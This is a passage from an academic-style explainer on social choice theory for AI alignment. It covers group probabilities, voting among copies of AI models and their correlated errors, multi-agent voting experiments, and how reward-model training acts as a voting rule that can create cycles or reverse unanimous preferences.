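| Members' ranges | Full unanimity, both given weight | Weakened unanimity | Weakened unanimity and weakened dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–50% and 40–60% | Within 40–50% | Within 10–60% | Within 10–60%, including all of 40–50% |
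| 10–30% and 40–60% | Impossible | Within 10–60% | Within 10–60%, including some value from 30% to 40% |
| 60–80% and 20–30% | Impossible | Within 20–80% | Within 20–80%, including some value from 30% to 60% |
| 20–80% and 20–80% | Within 20–80% | Within 20–80% | Exactly 20–80% |

Ordinary unanimity limits how wide the group's range of probabilities can be, and the dual condition limits how narrow it can be. When members' ranges overlap, the group's range must include every probability that all of them find plausible, so the group inherits their shared doubt and usually cannot use a single number. If the ranges do not overlap, the group can choose a single probability as a compromise.

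One objection to the weakened conditions is that people rarely value all the relevant outcomes identically. Kurata and Nakamura answer it with a thought experiment in which members exchange beliefs. The group must respect a unanimous preference if every member would keep it under every probability distribution that any member finds plausible. This version covers agreements between people whose values differ a little, and it places the same limits on the group's beliefs. A developer can apply it as a test after stakeholders agree on a policy, by asking each of them whether they would still support it if the others were right about the facts.

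### Choosing despite the remaining gaps

A group with a range of probabilities will often have several undominated options, and it may still have to choose one. Danan and colleagues show that almost any consistent way of completing the group's ranking amounts to giving each option the score

V = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility),

where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how cautious the group is about that option. An α of 1 resembles the precautionary principle, since it judges each option by its worst plausible result. Suppose the group uses the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8 for the reform that Ann and Bob value alike. The reform's expected utility runs from −50 to 10, so its score is 10 − 60α. The group prefers it to the status quo only if α is below one sixth.

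The dual condition rules out the completed ranking itself, because it requires the group to be undecided between two options whenever all members are. Kurata and Nakamura therefore have the group first combine its members' preferences, including any gaps, and then apply a rule such as this one to choose.

The order of these steps matters. If members first fill their own gaps according to how cautious they are, their preferences no longer follow expected utility. Danan and colleagues cite several results showing that a group of such members cannot respect unanimity if their values differ, even if their beliefs are identical. A developer therefore has a reason to ask people which probabilities they find plausible before asking them for a complete ranking of risky policies.

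### Unanimity about lotteries and their outcomes

Unanimity can also cause trouble when everybody agrees on the probabilities. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) uses such a case to argue against gaps in rankings of value. Its argument is about how good people's lives are, not what they prefer, but has the same structure when applied to a group's preferences.

Suppose the lives of an artist and a banker are incomparable (neither is better and they are not equally good), and remain so even if the artist earns slightly more. Two people face a choice between two lotteries, both decided by the same fair coin.

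| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | First person an artist, second a banker | First person a banker, second an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both artists, with slightly better lives | Both bankers |

Each person has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, but the artist's life is slightly better in Lottery 2. Lottery 2 is therefore better for each person, and seems better overall. Tarsney and colleagues call the principle behind this judgment Personal Good. It applies when each person has the same chance of existing in both lotteries. One lottery is then better than the other if it gives everyone at least as high a chance of reaching any given quality of life, and gives someone a higher chance of reaching some quality.

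Lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker, while Lottery 2 produces either two artists or two bankers. If the two careers are incomparable, one of each seems incomparable with either two artists or two bankers, and the slight improvement does not change this. So no possible outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any outcome of Lottery 1. Under a principle the paper calls Negative Dominance, one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Lottery 2 is therefore not better, which contradicts the first conclusion.

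The argument for Negative Dominance starts with a chooser who knows the probability of each outcome and prefers one outcome to another exactly when it is better. If she prefers no possible outcome of Lottery 2 to any possible outcome of Lottery 1, it is hard to see what could require her to choose Lottery 2.

The philosopher Caspar Hare described a related puzzle in which one person chooses between two options that depend on a coin toss. The first makes her an artist on heads and a banker on tails. The second makes her a banker on heads and a slightly better-off artist on tails. However the coin lands, the two results are incomparable, yet the second option offers better prospects. Many philosophers conclude that one should not compare lotteries state by state. Rejecting those comparisons does not remove the conflict in the two-person case, because Negative Dominance compares every possible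 result of one lottery with every possible result of the other. Preferring the second option in Hare's case is consistent with Negative Dominance, since the better-off artist's life is better than the ordinary artist's life.

Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument from single lives to populations. The extended argument also counts against views on which, for example, a more equal population with lower total welfare is incomparable with a less equal population with higher total welfare.

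### Replies to the argument

Tarsney and colleagues present the contradiction as a reason to think that no two lives are incomparable. They consider several ways of avoiding that conclusion and think the most natural is to reject Negative Dominance.

The models with several utility functions already do this. Suppose we score each life on freedom and financial security, giving the artist 4 and 1, the better-off artist 5 and 2, and the banker 1 and 5. We then add the two people's scores.

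| | Heads (freedom, security) | Tails (freedom, security) | Average (freedom, security) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 |
| Lottery 2 | 10, 4 | 2, 10 | 6, 7 |

Lottery 2's average is better than 5 and 6 on both scores, although neither of its results is. A group that counts freedom and security as its two utility functions therefore prefers Lottery 2. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that any group will violate Negative Dominance if it ranks lotteries by their average scores and ranks two outcomes only when one is at least as good as the other on every score.

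This reply suits people who think of incomparability as indeterminacy between several complete rankings. On this view, Lottery 2 is better if every acceptable ranking places it higher, even though rankings that give more weight to freedom do so because of heads and rankings that give more weight to security do so because of tails. Philosophers who hold that lotteries should be compared state by state, as several prominent defenders of incomparability do, cannot give this reply, because their principle entails Negative Dominance.

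Others may reject Personal Good, as the philosopher Ralf Bader has said he would. Egalitarians have a separate reason to reject it. Suppose two lotteries each give two people an even chance of a good life or a bad one. In the first, both people get good lives or both get bad ones. In the second, exactly one of them gets a good life. Personal Good implies that the lotteries are equally good, but an egalitarian who cares about equal outcomes may prefer the first.

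Another reply questions the step from claims about lives to claims about outcomes. If one artist and one banker are better than two artists because variety is valuable, that only strengthens the claim that no result of Lottery 2 is better. If two people with equal lives are better because equality is valuable, Tarsney and colleagues say that one could recreate the conflict by improving a life in Lottery 1 instead.

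The two principles also may not both hold without exception, because they can conflict even when all lives are comparable. In one of the paper's examples, a good life counts as +1 and a bad life as −1. The first lottery has infinitely many possible states. In the first state, one person exists and has a bad life. In the second, that person has a good life and two more people have bad ones. In the third, those three have good lives and four more have bad ones, and so on. Total welfare is −1 in every state. The kth state has a probability of ⅓ × (⅔)ᵏ⁻¹, so anyone who exists has a two-thirds chance of a good life. The second lottery swaps all the good and bad lives, so total welfare is always +1 but each person's chance of a good life is only one third. Personal Good implies that the first lottery is better. But if total welfare determines which outcome is better, Negative Dominance implies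 that the first lottery is not better.

In a group with undecided members, everyone chooses Lottery 2 when asked to compare the lotteries before the coin lands, but comparing the possible results with one another gives no reason to prefer either lottery. Because the two principles disagree in this way, a designer has to decide whether the group's ranking should follow members' prospects or the possible outcomes.

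In *Pareto for the People*, a talk based on joint work with Jeremy Goodman, Lederman (2025) has since offered a new argument that some possible situations are incomparable. If the argument succeeds, a ranking of what is better for everyone can have gaps even when every level of individual well-being is comparable with every other.

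## Majority voting among copies and near-copies of AI models

Every rule so far starts from a list of members. With people, the list is usually easy to draw up, but several AI agents on it may be copies of one model. Suppose nine agents vote on the drug-dose policies x, y and z. Five are copies of a model from family A and all rank x over y over z. Two agents from family B rank y over z over x, and two from family C rank z over x over y. (A model family is a set of models that share an architecture and usually much of their training.)

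| Vote | Family A (5 agents) | Family B (2 agents) | Family C (2 agents) | One vote per agent | One vote per family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | x | y | x | x wins 7 to 2 | x wins 2 to 1 |
| y against z | y | y | z | y wins 7 to 2 | y wins 2 to 1 |
| z against x | x | z | z | x wins 5 to 4 | z wins 2 to 1 |

If each agent gets one vote, the group adopts the copies' ranking whatever the other four agents want. The group's preferences therefore never form a Condorcet cycle, and its choices always satisfy choice consistency. If each family gets one vote instead, the votes form Condorcet's profile, which produces a cycle.

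This fits Arrow's theorem, which shows that only a dictatorship can guarantee a consistent ranking while meeting Arrow's other conditions. None of the nine agents is a dictator, because the other eight could outvote any one of them. But copies with the same instructions rarely change their votes independently, and if we treat the five as a single member, that member is a dictator.

Copies can decide the outcome even if they have no preferences. Suppose the five copies are undecided about every pair, and the other four agents all rank x over y over z. Simple majority produces the four's ranking, and absolute majority ranks no pair. But in Borah and colleagues' model, where undecided agents follow the ranking they expect from the group, every policy is undominated for five of the nine agents. All six rankings are therefore equilibria, including z over y over x, the reverse of the only preferences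 any agent has. Copies that read the same prompt may well expect the same ranking, and that shared expectation is enough to produce it.

### Counting agents, models, operators or people

An operator whose four agents lose a vote by 5 to 4 can start two more copies and win by 6 to 5. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part several times under different names (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*). Majority rule is not false-name-proof, which matters little in a meeting where people raise their hands but a lot online. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could trace only about 17,000 people behind them, or one person for about every 88 agents.

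Existing ways of proving that an account belongs to a distinct person rely on biometrics or social ties, which AI agents lack. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) concludes that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct entities. It suggests identifying them by fingerprints of the underlying model, statements from operators, or deposits of money.

A group can also protect itself by requiring a larger majority for change. If a share σ of all votes is fake, a change that half the genuine voters support can get up to (1 − σ)/2 + σ = (1 + σ)/2 of the votes, so the group has to require more than that. But the genuine voters have only 1 − σ of the votes. They can pass a change that they all support only if 1 − σ is greater than (1 + σ)/2, which means that σ must be below one third. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) reports the same limit for voting rules that protect the status quo in this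 way. If one operator runs all five copies in the example, and only one of their votes is genuine, four ninths of the votes are fake and this defence fails.

Under the unanimity rule, extra copies make no difference, because the outcome depends only on whether any member objects. An operator also gains nothing by submitting several different ballots if ballots may have gaps, because two ballots have the same effect as one containing only the judgments they share. A single ballot already gives the operator a veto.

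Groups that want to keep majority rule have to choose what gets a vote. Giving each model one vote requires a way to tell when two agents run the same model, and it is unclear whether a new version or a fine-tuned variant should get its own vote. Giving each operator one vote means that a company serving a million people has the same weight as a hobbyist, and it rewards anyone who registers under several names.

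Counting the people represented makes more sense when agents vote on behalf of users. If the five copies act for five users and the other four agents all act for one user, the copies' votes together should count five times as much as the other agents' votes together. If one user started all five copies and the other agents act for four different people, the copies' votes together should count a quarter as much. The ballots are identical in both cases, so the right weights can't be determined from the votes alone.

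*Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) describes a system in which a central authority authenticates one voting agent for each citizen. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) also proposes one agent per citizen, so that citizens can vote directly on every bill. Both proposals rely on each agent having accurate information about what its owner wants. In the 2018 paper's story, a citizen called Sylvia ignores the political agenda on most days, and her agent works out how to vote by searching for opinions online and consulting influential agents.

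One vote per person may not solve the problem of copies. If Sylvia is undecided, her agent's vote may reflect the model's habits instead of her views. Hosseini and colleagues found that language models tend to fill such gaps, often in the same way. A thousand undecided citizens with the same assistant could therefore cast nearly identical votes. Letting agents report "undecided" would avoid this, as long as the voting rule accepts such ballots.

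### How often models make the same mistakes

Using agents from different developers would help more if their models made errors independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer. They left out the other questions because two accurate models agree on most questions anyway.

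| Data set | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Rate if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. Counting votes by company would treat these two models as independent voters.

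Newer data show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly.

A common formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. If N voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they count as

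N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies it to repeated attempts by one model at competition mathematics, where eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.6. Telling the model to use a different strategy in each attempt did not fix the problem. As N grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth no more than ten.

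In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) measured these correlations for 17 models that answer questions about images, drawn from eight families. The correlations averaged 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 between models in different families. By the formula, five models from one family are worth about 1.4 independent voters, and even eight models from eight different families are worth only about 1.7.

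Bugaud also tested voting by family, which combines each family's answers into one and then takes a vote among the families, with more weight for the more accurate ones. On one benchmark, this method correctly answered 26% of the questions that the best model had got right but the ordinary weighted vote had got wrong. Those questions made up only 2.5% of the total, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points on a much larger group of easy questions, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Voting by family gives weak families more influence.

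A compromise worked slightly better, raising accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points on all three benchmarks. It divides each model's weight by s^0.4, where s is the size of the model's family, and gives more weight to families with a strong member. If we apply only the correction for family size to the nine agents, the five copies have a combined weight of 2.63 and each pair has 1.52. The two pairs together then outweigh the copies, so the cycle returns.

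Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied 28 language models on four tasks in which they had to approve or reject something, such as a piece of code or a factual claim. They treat each judgment as the sum of a part that all agents share and a part specific to each agent. More votes average out the individual parts but leave the shared part untouched. In a very large group of equally accurate agents, the majority is therefore wrong with probability

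Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where p is each agent's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their underlying judgments, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For open-weight models from different families, ρ was about 0.6. If each agent is right 80% of the time, the formula gives an error rate of about 14% however many agents vote, compared with 20% for one agent alone. When Li and Hai sampled the same model repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00, so extra votes added almost nothing.

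*Odds Law* (2026) shows that even when members share errors, the majority's error rate can fall toward zero as the group grows, provided the shared influences never make members more likely to be wrong than right on any question. Li and Hai's model doesn't meet this condition, because its shared part is sometimes large enough to mislead most agents.

### How similar models' preferences are

Agents that make the same mistakes can still have different preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then start the one they picked. When the tasks were questions to answer, a typical pair of models ranked the types of question similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.79. For example, most models preferred explaining concepts to recommending products. For occupational tasks, grouped by industry, the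 correlations were around 0.5 to 0.6, with a few pairs near or slightly below zero.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports much greater similarity. Across 3,000 everyday dilemmas, the values expressed in ten models' decisions correlated at 0.99 or more for every pair of models, while those of 47 people varied widely. But the models' average results also correlated at 0.99 with the people's average. Averaging over many dilemmas can hide disagreements about particular ones, so these figures do not show that the models would vote the same way.

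Models from the same family are also more likely to lean the same way on matters of opinion than models from different families, according to *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026). In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), larger and later Qwen models had values more similar to one another and further from those of people surveyed around the world. Majority votes among such models might rarely produce a cycle, but that consistency would be little evidence of whether people with more varied values would agree.

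Similarity is hard to interpret without a baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that language models' creative writing has become uniform. The original study treated two responses as convergent if their similarity score exceeded 0.8. Between 20% and 32% of response pairs that expressed different ideas also passed that threshold, because they answered the same prompt. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt did not explain all of their similarity.

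Agreement between models' preferences also needs to be compared with agreement among people, since two models may both choose an easy, harmless task over an offensive one just because almost anyone would. Wang and colleagues did not ask people to make the same choices, so their correlations cannot show whether models agree more than people do. Their models also had to pick an option each time, so the results cannot show when a model was undecided.

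### Voting and consensus in experiments

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) is the main comparison of methods for settling on an answer when AI agents discuss a question. In its standard set-up, three agents played different experts but all ran the same model, either the 8-billion or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They discussed each question for up to five rounds.

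Under the three consensus rules, the discussion ended when more than 50%, more than 66% or all of the agents agreed. Under the four voting rules, agents voted after the third round. Depending on the rule, they voted for one solution, ranked the solutions, approved as many as they liked, or divided points among them. A tie led to another round. If the group still had no result at the end, the first agent's solution was used. None of the voting prompts included an option to abstain.

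The table shows average scores for each type of rule, leaving out approval voting. The first three tasks test knowledge, and the last three test reasoning or reading comprehension.

| Task | Voting, 8B | Consensus, 8B | Voting, 70B | Consensus, 70B | One 70B agent reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
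| GPQA | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
| StrategyQA | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
| MuSR | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.8 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. With the smaller of their two models, consensus led by an average of 2.8 points on knowledge tasks, and voting led by 13.2 on reasoning tasks. Two thirds of voting's lead comes from MuSR, a set of murder mysteries. That part of the lead disappears with the larger model, and the researchers explain that the smaller one had failed to follow the MuSR prompt under consensus rules. On SQuAD 2.0, which tests reading comprehension, voting had a clear lead with both models.

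The lead on knowledge tasks may be mostly noise. With three agents, the "more than 50%" and "more than 66%" consensus rules both require two agents to agree, so they are effectively the same. Yet their scores on the same task differ by up to 3.5 points with the smaller model and 3.9 with the larger one.

Some SQuAD questions have no answer in the text, and agents should reply to these that the answer is unknown. Consensus did better than voting on these questions, especially when all agents had to agree, but worse on questions with an answer. Saying that a question has no answer differs from abstaining, because it is a definite view.

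Under approval voting, 59% of discussions on MMLU reached the last round without a clear winner, because agents often approved every solution, which produced ties. Kaesberg and colleagues attribute this to agreeableness, but an agent that approves everything might also be indifferent or undecided, and its ballot would look the same.

The agents also did better when they worked more independently. On StrategyQA, accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average when each agent drafted its own answer before seeing the others'. It rose by 7.4 points when agents could communicate only by seeing one another's solutions from the previous round.

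Other voting procedures allow abstentions. In *From Discovery to Decision* (2026), one model answers the same question repeatedly, and an abstention uses up an attempt without changing the vote count. Voting can stop early once the remaining attempts cannot change the result, such as when the leading answer is four votes ahead with three attempts left. This is the same reasoning as for necessary winners, with future votes in place of missing preferences.

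### Votes on facts and votes between preferences

In most of these experiments, each question has a right answer, so a vote is evidence about that answer. A second run of the same model adds very little evidence. A designer can therefore give copies and closely correlated models less weight without asking whom they represent.

A vote between preferences expresses what someone wants. If two users both want the assistant to give the range on the leaflet, each has a claim to be heard, even if the same model casts identical votes for them every time. Giving those votes less weight would penalise the users for agreeing or for choosing the same assistant. Correlated errors are therefore a poor guide to how much each preference should count. Conitzer and colleagues note that a developer might want to give less weight to evaluators who influence one another, but they leave open whether AI development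 should follow the democratic norm of treating all voters alike.

Accuracy also cannot show which voting rule best handles conflicting preferences. Kaesberg and colleagues' agents rarely disagreed completely. Under simple voting, three agents tie only if each votes for a different solution, which happened in fewer than 1% of first votes on MMLU. A Condorcet cycle requires more disagreement than such a tie.

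Two recent experiments do involve conflicting preferences. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) assigns every voter a ranking, including one voter controlled by a language model, and tests whether the model misreports its ranking to get a better result. It uses five voting rules, but every assigned ranking is complete and has no ties, so no voter is undecided.

In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025), 77 agents each represented one of Chicago's community areas in a vote on transport policy. The same policy won under ranked-choice voting and two forms of approval voting. This might mean that the result does not depend on the voting rule, or it could reflect the biases of GPT-4o, which all 77 agents ran. Repeating the vote with other models and comparing the ballots with those of residents could help separate these explanations.

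Some practical findings probably also apply to votes on preferences. Approval ballots may produce ties if agents approve everything, and discussion may make agents' answers more alike. A group that wants to know its members' separate preferences should therefore collect them before any discussion.

Many decisions combine both kinds of question. Agents' rankings of the drug-dose policies depend partly on how likely they think users are to misread a dose and partly on how they weigh helpfulness against safety. A developer could ask the agents to estimate the probability of misreading, giving less weight to copies, and ask users about their values, counting each person once. If the five copies put the probability at 10% and the other four agents put it at 40%, a plain average gives 23%, while averaging one estimate per family gives 30%.

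## Combining stakeholders' judgments in the training of a model

Developers who consult people about a model's behaviour often train a reward model on their choices between pairs of responses. They rarely ask people to vote on a policy. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that this method treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared opinion. If annotators disagree because their values differ, the training method acts as a voting rule, even if the developer didn't mean to choose one.

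### Bradley–Terry scores and the Borda count

Most reward models use the formula given earlier for an annotator's noisy choices, with the scores r(x) and r(y) in place of her utilities:

P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Training looks for the scores that give the smallest total loss, where each comparison that x wins against y adds

ln(1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

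If x and y have equal scores, the comparison adds 0.69 to the loss. It adds 0.13 if x scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if x scores 2 points lower.

Suppose each response can have any score, and annotators compare all pairs equally often. Raising r(x), the score of response x, lowers the loss from comparisons that x won and raises the loss from those it lost. These effects balance at the minimum, where the model's predicted win rate for x equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank responses by how many comparisons they won, as the Borda count does. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

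*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people compare three colours. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red wins 7 pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so fitting the model gives red the highest score, about 1.55, compared with 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The model therefore predicts that people prefer red to blue 58% of the time, although 60% of them prefer blue.

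Red does well because nobody ranks it last. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over those supported by a narrower majority. Critics object that this rewards bland responses.

The next stage of training can magnify small differences in score. In the idealised case, the trained model gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability in the original model) × e^(βr),

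where β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. If the original model was equally likely to name each colour, then with β = 1 the trained model says red 51% of the time and blue 38%. With β = 5, it says red 82% of the time and blue 18%.

Developers often replace the annotators' separate answers about each pair of responses with a single label, the majority's choice. A response's score then depends on how many rivals it beats, which is the Copeland rule. Blue beats both other colours, so it comes first. But the rule treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one, and it can produce ties. In a Condorcet cycle over three responses, each beats one rival, so all three get the same score. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) compares reward-model training in general to the Copeland rule, but the comparison fits only when the developer reduces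 the answers to majority labels before training.

### What happens to undecided annotators

Suppose 100 annotators compare responses x and y. Ten prefer x, one prefers y and 89 are undecided. If x and y are the only responses being scored, the gap between their fitted scores depends on how the developer records the 89 undecided annotators.

| Treatment of the undecided | Share for x | Score of x minus score of y |
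|---|---|---|
| Half a vote for each response | 54.5% | 0.18 |
| Dropped from the data | 90.9% | 2.30 |
| Forced to choose, and all choose y | 10% | −2.20 |
| Simple majority label for the pair | 100% | Grows without limit |

If β = 1 and the original model favours neither response, counting each undecided person as half a vote for each response makes the trained model choose x over y by odds of 1.2 to 1. Dropping the undecided people makes the odds 10 to 1, even though the ten people who prefer x have the same preferences in both cases.

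Forcing people to choose has a less predictable effect. If the 89 pick at random, x gets 54.5% of the votes on average, but y has about a 14% chance of winning the majority label. If they all follow the same habit, such as picking the response listed first, that habit determines the result.

Splitting a person's vote equally between two responses makes sense if they are indifferent, and dropping their answer makes sense if they want to leave the decision to others. Neither method records that a person is undecided and might object to either ranking. If answers are dropped, the ranking by score is also no longer guaranteed to match the Borda count, because annotators don't contribute equally to every pair. A response can then have the highest score without having the highest average win rate, depending on which responses it was compared with most often.

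The problem is worse when each annotator makes only one comparison. If half of all answers favour x, the annotators may be evenly split between strong opposing preferences, or none of them may care. Halpern and colleagues show why this matters by comparing a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a developer who wants to avoid leaving some people badly off would choose the first. Multiplying the utilities of one person from each half also favours the first, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

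Even average utility can be impossible to work out from the answers. Suppose one person prefers x by 10 units of utility and another prefers y by 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each picks her favourite more than 99% of the time, so the data look like an even split although x provides 5 more units in total.

Under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population. Asking people to pick the best of three responses or recording how long they take to answer can also help. But these methods assume that everyone has a complete set of utilities, so they cannot identify who is undecided.

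### Unanimous preferences that training reverses

The Borda count never ranks y above x if everyone prefers x. A real reward model can, because it calculates all scores from shared parameters instead of setting each one separately. Sharing parameters lets it score responses that no annotator has seen.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* how this can go wrong with a single annotator. In a version of their example, a reward model scores responses by two features, each with its own weight, and the squares of the weights must add up to 1.

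| Response | First feature | Second feature | Annotator's score (weights 0.5 and 1) | Fitted score (weights about 1.00 and 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator prefers c to b, but the fitted model ranks b above c. Response a differs greatly from the other two on the first feature, so training can reduce the loss most by putting almost all the weight on that feature. This lowers the loss on the other two comparisons, even though the model gets the one between b and c wrong.

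With several annotators, no explicit limit on the weights is necessary. If people disagree about a pair, a large difference in scores produces a high loss whichever response it favours, so the disagreement keeps the weights small. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case with six responses and two groups of annotators. Everyone prefers one response to another that closely resembles it, but the fitted model ranks the two the other way round. The paper's theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and many others. It assumes that scores are weighted sums of fixed features, as when a developer trains only the last layer of a reward model.

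More flexible models do not necessarily avoid the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can still occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They consider it especially relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Two or three principles will often all favor the same response, which is rare among thousands of people. With these principles, a response could get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

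Taking the majority label on each pair first doesn't solve this either. Ge and colleagues prove that if scores are weighted sums of features, any rule that uses only those labels can violate unanimity. They propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the response that beats the most rivals among those the model can put there without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule runs in polynomial time, but it requires knowing every majority and unanimous preference, which a developer with a few comparisons per person would have to estimate.

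Hollender and Kraiczy try to fix the data instead. If the feature differences between compared responses are spread evenly across all directions and have the same length, a linear reward model trained on those comparisons respects unanimity under suitable assumptions. It can still contradict a consistent majority ranking. Real data are unlikely to be spread so evenly, though a developer could get closer by choosing which responses to compare. None of these results measures how often training reverses a unanimous preference in practice.

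### How likely cycles are

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) covers all reward models, not only those that use the Bradley–Terry formula. If no pair is tied, scores can agree with every majority exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. A developer can look for cycles by checking groups of three responses, because any longer cycle implies a cycle of three.

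They then show that with at least three annotators and n responses to the same prompt, the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. As the number of responses grows, a cycle becomes almost certain. Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but the number of annotators can stay at three.

The theorem assumes that every annotator ranks all n responses without ties, and that annotators draw their rankings independently from the same distribution. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. In the more general version, each response has a weight, and the next place in a ranking goes to one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must lie between two fixed positive numbers, so even the worst response has some chance of ranking above the best.

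These assumptions leave out the kinds of agreement that prevent cycles. If the responses ran from permissive to restrictive and annotators had single-peaked preferences, they could rank a thousand responses without producing a cycle. The theorem also doesn't directly cover undecided annotators, whose missing preferences can prevent some cycles and create others. With only three responses, Liu and colleagues find that about 6% of randomly chosen mixtures of rankings produce a cycle.

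A cycle somewhere in the data may also do little harm. A hundred responses contain 161,700 groups of three, and the cycle may involve only bad responses. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. A developer who needs one good response can use the fourth.

Under the same assumptions, though, such a winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses, n, grows. Its probability falls roughly as 1/√n with three annotators, ignoring logarithmic factors, and roughly as 1/n with an even number of annotators.

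### Randomising over a cycle

A model does not have to give the same response every time. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to responses so that no other response or mixture of responses beats it on average. If one response beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. In Condorcet's profile, it picks each of the three policies a third of the time.

When the majorities in a cycle differ in size, the probabilities can be surprising. Among the nine members used to illustrate Heitzig's rules, x beats y by 7 to 2, y beats z by 6 to 3, and z beats x by 5 to 4, so the margins are 5, 3 and 1. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so x gets 3/9, y gets 1/9 and z gets 5/9. The most likely choice is z because it beats x, its strongest rival, and loses only to y, which is rarely chosen.

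Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to approximate such a lottery. The developer fits a model that predicts which of any two responses people prefer, rather than one that scores each response. Two language models then play a game in which the winner is the one whose response people would prefer. If the list of responses is fixed and there is no penalty for moving away from the original model, the game's equilibrium is a maximal lottery.

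The equilibrium preserves disagreement only when no response beats all the others. It then mixes responses, which is why Liu and colleagues present it as a way to preserve minority preferences. If one response does beat all the others, even with 51% of the vote, the model always gives that response. In the colour example, it always says blue, which two of the five people rank last.

A lottery over people would treat these minorities differently. If the model followed a randomly chosen person each time, it would say blue 60% of the time and red 40%. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies this rule for people whose utilities are weighted sums of the same features. It shows that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, and that a single model can give everyone the same expected benefit as the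 random choice. The proofs don't cover people who have no preference on some question, so a designer would still have to decide what the model does when such a person is drawn.

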